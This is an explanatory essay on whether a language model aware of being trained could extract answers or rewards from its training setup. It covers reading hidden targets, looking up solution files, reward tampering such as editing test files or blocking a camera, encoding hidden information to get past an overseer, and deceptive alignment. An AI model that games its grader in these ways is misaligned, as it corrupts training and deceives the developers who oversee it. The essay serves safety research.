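# Could a Model That Knows It Is a Program Extract the Right Answers from Its Own Training Setup?

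## What the worry is, and how training scores a model

Developers train a language model by having it predict each next word in a very large amount of text, keeping that word hidden, and adjusting the model whenever its prediction is poor. Suppose a model in training has learned a good deal from that text about how such models are made. Given the line "The ferry to the island leaves at", it could work out a likely next word from what it has learned about ferries and timetables. It could instead reason that it is a program, that another program is comparing its output with the real word, that this word must therefore be stored somewhere in the machine, and that reading it there would give a perfect score.

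If the attempt worked, and training strengthened whatever had produced it, the developers would end up with a model practised at getting answers out of its surroundings, though in their records it would look superb at predicting text. The question is whether this can happen, and how close real models have come to it. In this debate, a model has self-knowledge, which researchers also call situational awareness, if it has information about what it is and about being trained or tested, whether or not it is conscious.

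### How training turns an answer into a number

The word that really comes next in the text is the target. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter, set out the standard recipe for using it. The model reads the words so far and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The training program then looks at just one of these probabilities, the one on the target, and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the target:

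loss = −ln p(target)

Suppose the hidden word is "noon" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2. The loss is then 1.61. If the model had given it 0.5, the loss would be 0.69, and at 0.01 it would be 4.61. At a probability of 1 the loss is 0, the lowest possible. The program averages the losses over all the words in a batch of text.

Nobody has to write an answer key for this, because the text already contains the answers. The model predicts each word from the words before it, and that word then becomes part of the input for predicting later words. The input and the answers are the same passage, shifted by one place, and both are in the same machine. Only a mask in the program keeps the model from using later words in its predictions.

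Even the best possible forecaster could not reach zero loss on every word by prediction alone. A sentence that begins "The ferry leaves at" might continue with "noon", "six" or "dawn", and the forecaster would give "noon" a probability equal to the share of cases in which it follows. It would therefore have some loss on almost every line. A model that already had the next word could give it probability 1 every time, so access to the target would lower the loss further than any amount of skill could.

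To lower the loss, the training program changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. It does this by gradient descent. For each batch, it calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and how steeply, then takes a small step that way. It calculates these slopes by backpropagation, which takes the formula for the network and the loss, starts at the loss, and works back layer by layer using the chain rule of calculus.

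The network gives each word a raw score, and a standard function (softmax) turns these scores into probabilities. Raising the target's raw score by a small amount lowers the loss by (1 − p) times that amount, which is 0.8 times in the ferry example. Raising a wrong word's raw score increases the loss in proportion to that word's probability. These rates are the slopes at the starting point. When p reaches 1, they are all zero and the weights stop changing, so a model that could read every target would also stop its own training.

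Training starts with next-word prediction on web text. Developers then train the model with the same kind of loss on instructions paired with correct responses. In the next stage, the model produces its own answers and something scores them, usually as part of reinforcement learning (RL). Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement learning* describes a loop in which the model generates a response, a reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights based on the score. The score is called the reward, and RL makes well-rewarded responses more likely. The grader is whatever assigns the reward, which can be a program, another model or a person.

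*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a simple grader from a project that reproduced the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. An answer scores 2 points if it matches the stored solution, −1.5 if it doesn't, and −2 if it is missing or unreadable. Correct formatting adds 1 point and bad formatting subtracts 1. Suppose a model makes eight well-formatted attempts at a problem and two are right. Those two score 3 each and the other six score −0.5 each, so the average is 0.375. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, compares attempts at the same problem with one another, so it makes the two right ones more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

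For programming tasks, the grader can run the model's code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a grader that runs each program on a set of test cases fixed in advance. When the model is allowed to use tools, each sampled attempt also includes the tool calls and their results, as *Training Pipeline*, a set of course notes, explains. The reward then applies to the whole attempt, including the steps that led to the answer.

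### Three ways to a perfect score

An exploit is any way of getting the answer or the score from the setup instead of by doing the task. The ferry story is a case of reading the target, in which the training process holds the answer and information about it reaches the model along an unintended path, called a leak. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes (2019) gives what he calls a silly example of a leak, a computer that takes longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0. A model with access to timing information would learn the pattern and predict better, without identifying a memory chip as its source.

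A model can also find the answer through its tools if they can reach a copy. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes SWE-RL, a method for training models to repair software. Its grader measures how closely the model's repair resembles the one the project's developers accepted. That repair is stored outside the training program, in the project's history, so a model with web access might look it up. This is an exploit if the model was supposed to work out the repair itself, but not if it is being trained as a research assistant, whose job includes looking things up.

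The remaining route is to change the score itself. In the discussion under *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Byrnes describes the classic disaster story in which a program that maximises a "reward" number in register 94 of its computer overwrites the register with the largest number that fits. A present-day version would be a coding model that edits the file containing its tests. Researchers call this reward tampering. It is one kind of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

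All three end in a perfect score, but for different reasons. The nominal loss, which the formula defines, can differ from the recorded loss, which the computer stores.

| Route | Probability on "noon" | Nominal loss | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guess | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Reading the target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finding the answer through tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing the score | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0 |

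A model that reads or finds the word gives the right word, and the formula returns zero. A model that changes the score can do so without improving its answer. Grading the output again on a clean machine therefore exposes a changed score but not a copied answer, which is still correct. To catch the copying, someone has to look at how the model arrived at the answer, or give it a new problem whose answer isn't available to it.

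"Right" here means matching the target. An answer copied from the answer key repeats any mistake in it. If the target is a handful of test cases, a program that just returns the expected outputs will pass those tests but fail on other inputs.

### From a thought experiment to a command line

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote both of those 2019 posts about systems that learn only by prediction. In the July post, he proposed building one with no concept of itself. In August, he answered an expected objection that a system that scores points for predicting hidden parts of files would manipulate people, or hack itself, to get easy files full of zeros. He thought it wouldn't, because gradient descent edits the model so that it would have done better on the example it has just seen. This doesn't favour seeking easier examples, provided the developers set the data and their order beforehand.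 He later added a note saying he had become less confident in this passage.

Byrnes's *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021) distinguishes prediction from what he calls postdiction. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained by postdiction, guessing words that somebody had probably written years before. The answer was already fixed, so the model could gain nothing by trying to make its guess come true. By contrast, a system that forecasts share prices can make its guesses come true if traders see its forecasts and buy accordingly. Byrnes left open one exception, that a postdicting model might learn to "hack into the answer by row-hammer or whatever". *Machine Learning Based Rowhammer Mitigation* describes row-hammer as a weakness of memory chips in which electrical interaction between neighbouring rows flips stored bits. Byrnes expected backpropagation to give some protection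 even then, because it works from the formula and doesn't take such side effects into account.

A model like GPT-3 is very unlikely to extract the hidden word from its training setup. During next-word training, such a model only does arithmetic. It can't open files or run commands, so it could reach the word only if its arithmetic happened to disturb the hardware in just the right way.

*Gradient hacking via actual hacking* (2023) tried to make the idea less exotic. The post imagines alien scientists training a human captive to predict alien text by surgically altering the captive's brain slightly after every wrong answer. The instructor leaves a card with the answer in view. The captive reads it, so the surgeons find almost nothing to correct, and the aliens conclude that the captive is exceptionally good at prediction. The post adds that real training runs on ordinary software that contains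 bugs, including a machine-learning library with hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

A commenter saw little promise in hunting for bugs, at least in the small training script the post used as an example, which consists of simple numerical operations and looked "pretty safe". But the commenter added that if a developer lets a model execute code during training, the word "hack" hardly applies, because the developer meant the model to run code.

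Reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers is now common practice. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, gained much of their skill this way. Coding models also practise with tools. A model with a command line can list a directory, open a file and read it before answering. If it can reach the solutions or the grader's own code, exploiting them takes the same skills as doing the task.

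A rule-based grader is hard to manipulate when the model can only submit an answer, but much less so once the model can edit the files that the grader reads. Developers were confident in such graders early on. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and a month later the DeepSeek-R1 team kept neural reward models out of its reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when a model learned to hack training environments that Anthropic uses for its real products. The researchers had first taught the model about hacking strategies, so the experiment does not show how often a model would discover them unaided.

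### What the evidence has to establish

For the ferry story to come true in full, four things must hold, and each is a separate question for the evidence.

In next-word training, a model would need a bug or a hardware fault to reach the answer or the score, but in a coding environment, one carelessly set file permission may be enough.

A model will sometimes find the answers by chance, because RL samples a great many attempts and a few of them will open the file that contains them. Finding a leak this way is not evidence that the model had worked out what it was. A model could also start looking for the answers through deliberate reasoning, as in the ferry story, and this is where self-knowledge would matter most.

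A model will learn to repeat an exploit only if the training signal reinforces the attempt. It will not learn to do so from an exploit that occurs once and leaves the weights unchanged or moves them in an unrelated direction.

The habit may or may not carry over to new settings. A model that scored higher by using a file of solutions in one environment may have learned only about that file, or it may have learned to look for solutions first in any environment.

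If the answer to any of these questions is no, the chain breaks, but part of it can still do harm. For example, an exploit that never spreads beyond one environment still makes the scores there unreliable and wastes the training.

The question about credit also separates training from evaluation. In an evaluation, developers run the model on a test without changing its weights. If the model looks up the answers, the result misleads whoever reads it, but the model stays the same unless the developers feed the result back, for instance by training it further on its successful transcripts. Cheating can also affect which model they keep if they use test scores to choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. No weights change, but they may keep a copy that cheated. When a model looks up the answers to a test, it shows that the answers were reachable and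 that something led it to try. The model may be acting on a habit from training, but developers cannot tell from the test alone whether training ever rewarded such a habit.

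## Whether the training signal rewards reaching the answer by an exploit

Suppose a model's arithmetic disturbed the hardware in just the right way, and the training program recorded a loss of zero. According to Byrnes, backpropagation would not strengthen whatever caused this just because it improved the loss. He was replying to a commenter under *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, who had argued that if flipping bits in memory improves the loss, the gradient will push the model towards doing it. The commenter accepted his explanation.

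### Backpropagation follows the formula

A model with weights θ has a nominal loss f(θ), which is the value the formula gives, and a recorded loss F(θ), which is the value the computer stores. Normally the two agree. Byrnes considers weights for which merely running the model corrupts the processor, so that they differ. Backpropagation computes ∇f, the slope of f with respect to each weight, from the operations the programmer wrote down, and these don't include a flipped memory bit. A dip in F that is absent from f therefore doesn't steer the weights. Byrnes concluded that a model that stumbled on a working bit-flipping strategy would be as likely to lose it again as to keep it.

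Some training methods other than backpropagation would reinforce an exploit that lowers the recorded loss. In trial and error, the program changes some weights, runs the model again and keeps the change if the recorded loss has fallen. In numerical differentiation, it changes each weight slightly, reruns the model and uses the change in the recorded loss to calculate the slope. Both methods rely on the recorded loss, so both would find the exploit and keep it. They are also very slow. Byrnes points out that a network with a million weights needs 1,000,001 runs for a single numerical gradient, whereas backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass. Developers use backpropagation because it is fast, and protection against this kind of exploit is a side effect.

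A made-up example shows the difference. The model has one weight, θ, and its nominal loss is f(θ) = (θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3. A hardware fault makes the computer record a loss of 0 whenever θ is between 5.0 and 5.1. At each step, the training program moves θ downhill by 0.0003 times the slope.

Backpropagation starts at θ = 5.05, inside the faulty region. The recorded loss there is 0, but the slope of the formula is 2 × (5.05 − 3) = 4.1, so the first step lowers θ by about 0.0012. Each step shortens the distance to 3 by 0.06%, and after 42 steps θ is below 5.0, outside the faulty region. The recorded loss jumps from 0 to almost 4, and θ keeps moving towards 3.

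If θ starts at 4.995, just outside the region, a numerical gradient can be estimated from the recorded loss 0.01 to either side. That loss is 0 at 5.005 and 3.94 at 4.985, so the estimated slope is about −197, although the formula's slope is +3.99. The next step moves θ up to 5.054, inside the region. Both measurements are now 0, so the estimated slope is 0 and θ stops moving. A weight that started at 6 would have to cross the region to reach 3. Backpropagation would take it across in about 80 steps, but with a numerical gradient it would get stuck at the edge.

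Byrnes conceded that a hardware fault could also disrupt the gradient calculation, but he didn't expect training to then lock in the error and search for more reliable versions of it, as trial and error would. He called backpropagation an improvement but not a complete solution. His argument also doesn't cover a model that arises for a reason other than reward, such as its simplicity, which another commenter suggested.

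### Faults that change the slopes

The protection left after that concession depends on which numbers the fault affects. Byrnes's post doesn't discuss this, and the cases below are inferences from the rules of backpropagation.

Backpropagation starts from the model's probabilities and the target, which give slopes like the 0.8 in the ferry example, and then uses the activations, the values that each layer computed on the way forward. It doesn't use the final loss, so a fault that overwrites only that number will make the developers' graphs wrong but won't affect the weights. The slopes will change if a fault alters the target or the activations.

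In the toy case, the target is 3 and the output is θ. If the fault overwrites the stored 3 with the current value of θ, the computer calculates the slope as 2 × (θ − θ) = 0. A weight at 5.05 therefore stays there, so training neither rewards the exploit nor removes it.

Next-word training is slightly different, because the target is a single word and the slopes vanish only when the model gives that word a probability of 1. Suppose the model gives "six" a probability of 0.6, and a fault replaces the true word, "noon", with "six". The update makes "six" more likely. If this keeps happening, the model becomes more certain of whatever it already guessed, and the slopes shrink towards zero. But a real training run has many other examples in each batch. Where the fault doesn't occur, ordinary slopes keep changing the weights, which may eventually break the exploit.

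A leak into the activations is more serious. Suppose the next word is "noon" half the time and "six" the other half, and a fault puts a number s among the activations. This number is +1 when the hidden word is "noon" and −1 when it is "six". A later weight w multiplies s, and the product is the raw score of "noon" minus that of "six". At w = 0, the model gives each word a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A higher w favors "noon" when s is +1 and "six" when s is −1, so training raises w on every example. By w = 5, the model gives the right word a probability of 0.993 and the loss is 0.007.

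Backpropagation has trained the model to use the leaked answer, even though the leak doesn't appear in the formula. The part of the formula after the leak takes s as an ordinary input regardless of how s got its value, so the model can use s without information about where it comes from.

The weights that *cause* a leak get no training signal for causing it. Suppose s carries the answer only while some earlier weight v is large enough to disturb a row of memory. The formula contains no path from v through the memory chip to s, so backpropagation calculates no slope for that path. Other influences move v up or down, so the leak may close as easily as it opened.

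So in next-word training, if a bug or a badly prepared dataset supplies the answer whatever the model does, gradient descent will train the model to use it, as has happened with real leaks. But gradient descent doesn't reinforce actions the model has to take to get the answer out. The ferry story is an example of this second case, because its model reasons its way to a hidden word and goes to fetch it.

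### Reinforcement learning uses the recorded reward

In RL, the training program has no formula linking the weights to the reward. It can't take the slope of a test suite or of a person's opinion. It samples attempts, gets a number for each and, in the simplest version, changes the weights by

(reward − average reward) × slope of the attempt's log-probability

Backpropagation computes how to change the model's weights to make the same attempt more or less likely. The training program multiplies that change by the reward, which is whatever number the grader recorded. If the model edited the test file and the grader recorded a pass, the update makes editing the test file more likely.

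This is the trial and error that Byrnes contrasted with backpropagation. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* gives the example of a robot that starts by moving at random. If a movement brings reward, the robot will probably repeat it, and from then on it does so partly because of the movement's effect on the outside world.

How quickly an exploit spreads depends on how often the model tries it. Take a set of problems on which an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time and an exploit always works. If the model uses the exploit in a share π of its attempts, its average reward is 0.3 + 0.7π. Let training adjust a single number, the log-odds of the exploit, which is ln(π/(1 − π)). With a learning rate of 1, each step raises the log-odds by

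0.7 × π × (1 − π)

The 0.7 is the exploit's advantage in reward. It is multiplied by π because the program can reinforce exploits only when the model attempts them, and by 1 − π because the program needs honest attempts to compare them with. A step raises the log-odds by only 0.007 when π is 1%, compared with 0.175 when π is 50%.

| Share of attempts using the exploit at the start | Steps until it reaches 50% |
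|---|---|
| 10% | 19 |
| 1% | 155 |
| 0.1% | 1,450 |
| 0.01% | 14,300 |
| 0% | never |

These figures are averages over many attempts and assume that each step is small. If the model has a separate raw score for each of the two options, as language models do for words, both scores move, so the exploit needs half as many steps.

An exploit that starts out ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as long to become common, and for most of that time it is hard to notice. An exploit that starts in 1% of attempts takes 155 steps to reach 50%. It takes 73 steps to reach 2%, and only the last 19 to go from 10% to 50%. Developers who sampled transcripts halfway through would see an exploit in about one attempt in fifty.

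The calculation also suggests how many exploits the grader has to catch. If it gives zero reward to those it catches, an exploit's average reward is the share it misses. When honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, the grader has to catch more than 70% of exploits before RL starts to discourage them. When honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, it only has to catch more than 20%. Exploits therefore have the largest advantage over honest attempts on problems the model can't yet solve.

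GRPO strengthens this effect because it divides each attempt's lead over the group's average reward by the spread of rewards in the group. If seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth succeeds by an exploit, its normalised lead is about 2.6, compared with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds. If all eight attempts are honest and fail, the weights don't change, so on a problem that is too hard for the model, an exploit can be the only thing that RL reinforces.

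### Does real training behave like this?

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, has some evidence that the training signal rewards reaching the answer by an exploit. The company's researchers borrowed from population genetics to derive an equation of the same form as the one above. In theirs, the log-odds of a behaviour rise in proportion to π(1 − π) and to its reward advantage, measured in standard deviations within a group of attempts. Behaviours with an advantage become more common, those with a disadvantage become less common, and those with neither stay as common as they were before RL.

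Before RL began, the researchers used a few dozen groups of attempts to measure how common a behaviour was and how well it scored. They fitted one learning constant on a single run and reused it. With these numbers, the equation correctly predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A related equation for the reward itself predicted the gains on each part of the reward across 318 training runs, with a correlation of 0.79. The misbehaviours they describe trying to remove were mild, such as unnecessary formatting and heavy use of templates. The equation doesn't depend on the behaviour being mild, but they don't report testing it on a model that looks for answer files.

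The same report has an example of the bottom row of the table. The researchers wanted the model to say when it didn't know an answer, which it rarely did at first. They reasoned that RL can only reinforce a behaviour that is already present, so they first trained the model on examples, two-thirds of which were of declining to answer. The same reasoning applies to unwanted behaviour. RL will not teach a model to look for the answers if it never does so, but if anything gets it to try occasionally, including what it has read about how models are trained, RL can reinforce those attempts.

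An early version of the reward also scored confident and hedged answers differently, and the model learned to exploit the grader's habit of inferring confidence from wording. The researchers simplified the scoring and tightened the grader's instructions.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* covers the case where the model is also learning to do the task properly. The simulated model can fail, make a faithful attempt that works 80% of the time, or use a hack that always works. If faithful attempts and hacks are equally common at the start, the model ends up using the hack. If hacks are much rarer, the model learns the faithful solution first. But once it makes mostly faithful attempts, the only reward left to gain is on the 20% of them that fail, and with enough further training the model shifts to the hack. In the earlier worked example, a faithful success rate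 of 80% would increase the 155 steps to about 540.

Geodesic also ran the simulation with small random samples of attempts, as real RL does. In some runs, starting points that had looked safe then ended at the hack because the model happened to sample it early. When two actions earn the same reward and a third earns less, whichever of the two starts out more common pulls further ahead. So an exploit that was more common early on could still win even if the model became good enough to match its score without it. The researchers present these results as a source of intuitions and say they don't prove that language models behave the same way.

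In both of these models, training reinforces an exploit that no one, including the model, planned. A commenter on *Physics of RL* described the same process for reward tampering, in which a model tampers a little at random, training makes it tamper more, and eventually it does so reliably. The post itself is about reward-seeking, which means letting behaviour depend on what one believes the grader rewards. In its toy model, adding environments favours reward-seeking over learning each task separately if reasoning about the grader helps on average, and if what the model learns about the grader in one environment carries over to others at least as well as ordinary skills do. With enough environments, even a pattern that is very rare at the start can take over. The result rests on some strong assumptions, which the post lists, including a clean split of attempts into those that reason about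 the grader and those that don't.

### Guesses that make themselves true

A model could also exploit its training setup by changing the world so that a later answer is easier to get right. Training methods differ in whether they reward such delayed gains.

Next-word training doesn't reward reaching the answer by an exploit, because it is postdiction, meaning that the answer is already fixed when the model guesses. Byrnes contrasts it with predicting at eight o'clock that a train will arrive early, learning after nine that it is late, and then working out what one should have thought at eight. In the train example, the guess has time to have an effect before the result is known. Abram Demski's parable of the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary prediction machine, is about predictions that come true because of their own effects. This can only happen if someone acts on the guess before the answer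 is settled.

*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* describes how the share-price forecaster could drift into this without any plan. Suppose people secretly watch its forecasts and buy when it forecasts a rise, but do nothing when it forecasts a fall. Their buying makes its forecasts of rises come true more often than its forecasts of falls, so training gradually teaches it never to forecast a fall. Byrnes suggests either not acting on the system's forecasts or telling it when people have acted on them, so that it can learn the real reason for the rise.

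Self-knowledge isn't necessary for this. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical case in which operators repeatedly put the same question to a forecaster. Each time, the forecaster takes its previous forecast into account and gives a different answer, until it reaches a fixed point, which is a forecast that stays correct after people have heard it. Suppose the number of passengers on the ferry is 300 minus half the number forecast, because people stay away when they expect a crowd. A forecast of 300 brings 150 passengers, a forecast of 150 brings 225, and a forecast of 225 brings about 188. The forecasts close in on 200, the only correct one.

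Backpropagation can reach a fixed point without favouring one where accurate prediction is easy. It treats the outcome as given, so it moves the forecast towards what happened without calculating a slope for the forecast's effect on what happened. Byrnes's argument about f and F applies here too, with the outside world in place of the faulty memory chip. If there were two fixed points, and accurate prediction were much easier at one of them, backpropagation would tend to settle on whichever was nearer to where it started.

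Selection on recorded results can change that. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a very small prediction problem. In each round, the learner guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. A guess above 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error in that round, but it reduces later error by making the other number perfectly predictable in the next round. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent didn't learn to make such guesses.

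The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. The learners often began making the bad guess, although the loss was unchanged. Gradient descent didn't reward them for making later rounds easier, but a learner that happened to do so had a better record and was therefore more likely to be copied. In a simulated news feed, adding population-based training led to earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

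Developers who choose among checkpoints by test score are making the same kind of selection. Choosing once among a few copies is a much weaker form of it, because it can only pick out what is already there. If developers keep copying the best performers and training them further, the process again becomes a form of trial and error on the recorded score, and they lose some of the protection that backpropagation gave them.

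### Credit for earlier steps

Within a single passage, next-word training still doesn't reward the model for trying to make later words easier to predict. The model's guess at one word doesn't change the next word, because the program feeds it the real text either way. Suppose "noon" and "six" are equally likely, and whatever follows "noon" is easier to predict. A model that gives "noon" a probability of 0.9 raises its average loss on that word from 0.69 to 1.20, with no gain on later words. Later losses do affect how the model processes earlier words, since backpropagation can teach it to pick up information it will need further on, but they don't give it a reason to misstate its guess.

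RL usually works in episodes, each of which is one complete attempt at a task. For a coding model, an episode may include dozens of commands. Each action can affect what happens later in the episode, and the final reward counts towards every action. If the model opens a file of solutions in its third command and submits a copied answer in its fortieth, a perfect score makes both actions more likely.

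Training normally credits an action only for reward earned in the same episode. *IID vs Myopia* notes that training in separate episodes gives a model no benefit from strategies that span episodes, so it has no need to learn them. If a model left a copy of the solutions where a later attempt would find it, the later attempt would get the higher score and the credit.

Developers could try to shorten the credit further, so that each step is credited only with its own immediate reward. They would usually do this with a discount factor, γ. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ to the power k, so with γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Krueger and colleagues found that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee that an agent will act only for immediate reward. They had an agent play a repeated game against its own previous move, in which cooperating reduced its immediate reward but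 increased its reward in the next round. With γ at 0 the agent should never have cooperated, but agents trained with Q-learning, a common RL method, sometimes did.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method developed around this idea at Google DeepMind. A model trained only on immediate rewards might never learn to plan, so the method adds a second reward at each step, based on how useful an overseer thinks the step is likely to be. The overseer judges this without seeing the results. The model can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, but only those the overseer considers a good idea in advance.

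In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of those tests it passed. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its recorded reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of proper tests. With MONA, the recorded reward was lower and the code was better.

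The two methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how they assigned credit. For example, thorough and trivial tests might both score 1, while the code then scores 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. Ordinary RL would make trivial tests more likely, because they lead to a total of 2 rather than 1.6. MONA would update the test-writing step using only that step's score, which is 1 in both cases, so it would favour neither. Models under both methods tried the trick during training, but only those under ordinary RL learned it.

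Another of their experiments involved reward tampering. On a small grid, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a block going in. An agent that first pushes a block in front of the camera can score with both blocks, which increases its total reward if this takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that considered only the next step didn't learn to block the camera, while agents with a long enough horizon did. When the researchers made the overseer's judgements less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but there was usually still a range of horizons in which they did it without tampering.

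The protection depends on keeping results out of the overseer's judgement. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a model that rewrote loan applications to omit the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. They constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision. In one version, they scored each rewritten application by whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision from it. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten application, so the exploit returned.

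MONA also does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected output, all in the step that earned the reward. A coding model with a command line normally needs at least two steps to look up the answer, because it has to read the file before it can copy the contents. An overseer who understood why the model was reading the file could refuse to reward that command. If the answer was already on the screen, the model could copy it without an earlier step for the overseer to catch.

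A model trained with MONA will probably perform worse, since it won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. The researchers' example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems and would first try closer monitoring for reward hacking.

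## Whether a model that knows what it is would go after its score

RL can strengthen an exploit only once the model has tried it. A model that has worked out that it is in training might try one on purpose to get a better score. Researchers disagree about whether training would give a model that aim. Byrnes's first idea was to avoid the problem by building a system that is unaware of its own existence.

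### An oracle with no concept of "me"

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes proposed a system that would learn to predict hidden parts of internet data. People would use it by searching its model of the world. To find a treatment for cancer, they would ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years, then test the treatment described in that scenario.

The oracle could still learn facts about itself in the third person. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from news stories that an AI project was using that machine. It would not conclude that the project was "me", because its world-model would have no entry for "me". Byrnes thought that no amount of third-person information would give it a first-person perspective, and he compared this to Hume's point that you can't derive what ought to be from what is.

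Byrnes thought a system needs two kinds of knowledge to interfere with the world on purpose. It has to represent its own operations, such as writing a 0 to a register, and it has to know what those operations cause. It would be very hard to keep a system that reads the internet from learning about causes, so he wanted to keep it from representing its own operations. He saw this as a hardware and software design problem, and noted that a bug could defeat the design. For example, if a program's result depends on which of two operations finishes first, information about the physical computer can leak into the world-model.

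A commenter accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe and doubted only that anyone could build one, writing that "we have no idea how to do this". A predictor that knows it affects the world can often predict the world better, so a search for the best predictor may well find one that has a model of itself. Byrnes then corrected one of his own examples, an idealised predictor that searches through all possible programs, because the program it picked might not be self-unaware.

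Chatbot developers have since taken the opposite approach. They train their models to describe themselves as AI systems, and the models also learn from a lot of text about how developers build and train such systems.

Another commenter doubted that a lack of self-knowledge would be enough. Byrnes replied by distinguishing between systems that repeat an action because it happened to work and systems that choose an action because they foresee its result. He thought only foresight about the real world was unusually dangerous, and he asked for an example of a catastrophe that could happen without it. The commenter imagined a program that only tries to fill memory with zeros. It stumbles on a security gap that lets it write to more memory, then on network requests that bring back more zeros and flood the internet with traffic. A few steps later it is producing enough radiation to kill all life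 on Earth, without ever having a concept of itself. The commenter admitted that the story needs a lot of luck, but pointed out that evolution had produced complex results by an equally simple process. Finding an exploit in a training environment takes much less luck, because RL makes so many attempts.

### Why each step of a computation happens

By 2021, Byrnes had decided that "self-awareness" was the wrong term for what worried him. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* instead distinguishes the reasons for each step of a computation by the kind of consequence involved. Some consequences lie within the intended algorithm and would be the same if the program ran in encrypted form in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. Others pass through the outside world, as when a step disturbs a neighbouring row of memory. Byrnes calls these 4th-wall-breaking, after the imaginary wall between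 actors and their audience.

A model does within-universe processing if none of its operations is more likely because of an anticipated effect outside the algorithm. Otherwise, it does 4th-wall-breaking processing. Having an outside effect isn't enough to make processing 4th-wall-breaking, since practically every operation has one, if only a little heat. A model can anticipate an effect in this sense without having a plan. His robot that repeats a movement because it once brought reward does 4th-wall-breaking processing, even if the robot has no information about what it is.

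A model can also have self-knowledge without going after its score. Byrnes imagines a model that predicts video frame by frame and, along with each new frame, has to predict its own internal activity from the frame before. It might learn some of the patterns and so form a partial model of itself, but it would still be doing ordinary prediction. It would break the fourth wall only if it changed its activity now to make the next targets easier to predict.

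So self-knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for going after the score. It is still unclear whether a model that has it would start to choose its operations for their effects on the outside world. Byrnes conceded that this can happen to people, since some who believe they live in a simulation presumably try to influence whoever is running it. But people already choose their actions for their consequences, so this is a small step for them. He thought it would be a much bigger step for a model that only predicts, though he called his argument a hunch.

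Byrnes also discussed a less direct route, in which a model may have to work through a person's reasoning to predict what that person will do. If the person suspects that the world is a simulation and is determined to break out, the model might carry out the steps of the escape while imagining them. Byrnes found the logic "pretty sound" but was mildly optimistic, because he expected the predictor to be one part of a larger system, which could learn not to emulate such people step by step.

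### A model that arises because it is simple

Byrnes's hunch depends on what training gives a model an incentive to do. By his definition, a model has an incentive to do something if doing a little of it improves the score and doing more improves it further. Gradient descent can then strengthen the behavior in small steps. He thought a predictor that sometimes chose its operations for their effects on the computer would predict no better than one that never did, so training would give it no incentive to choose them that way.

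A commenter named Evan replied that training could produce such a model without any incentive of this kind. Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and training may favour the simplest. That might be a model with its own goal, which performs well in training because doing so serves the goal. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Evan expected it mainly because it is simple, "despite the fact that there wasn't any explicit selection pressure" for it.

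Byrnes answered that simplicity doesn't rule out other explanations. Suppose weight number 9876 has the value 1.2345. This may be because the best-scoring model has that value there. It may also be because the weight belongs to a strategy that exploits row-hammer, in which case it would have a different value on chips without that weakness. Both explanations can be true, but only the second implies that the model is choosing operations for their outside effects. Evan agreed, but replied that Byrnes had ruled out such strategies by arguing that nothing favoured them, and that simplicity might favour them.

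Byrnes then argued that a scheming predictor wouldn't be the simplest one. He found the simplicity argument very plausible for a robot trained by RL to manufacture widgets. The robot has to substitute materials, negotiate with suppliers and repair itself, so it has to plan. The simplest robot that does this well might combine its planning ability with a very simple goal, such as turning every pixel of its camera white, and would keep making widgets as long as that helped it reach the goal. A text predictor doesn't need to plan anything in the real world, and one that couldn't would be simpler and equally accurate.

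Evan and Byrnes disagreed mainly about whether planning is a separate component that has to be added to a predictor. Evan thought it might come with abilities that a good predictor needs anyway, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies. Byrnes thought not, but said he wasn't very certain.

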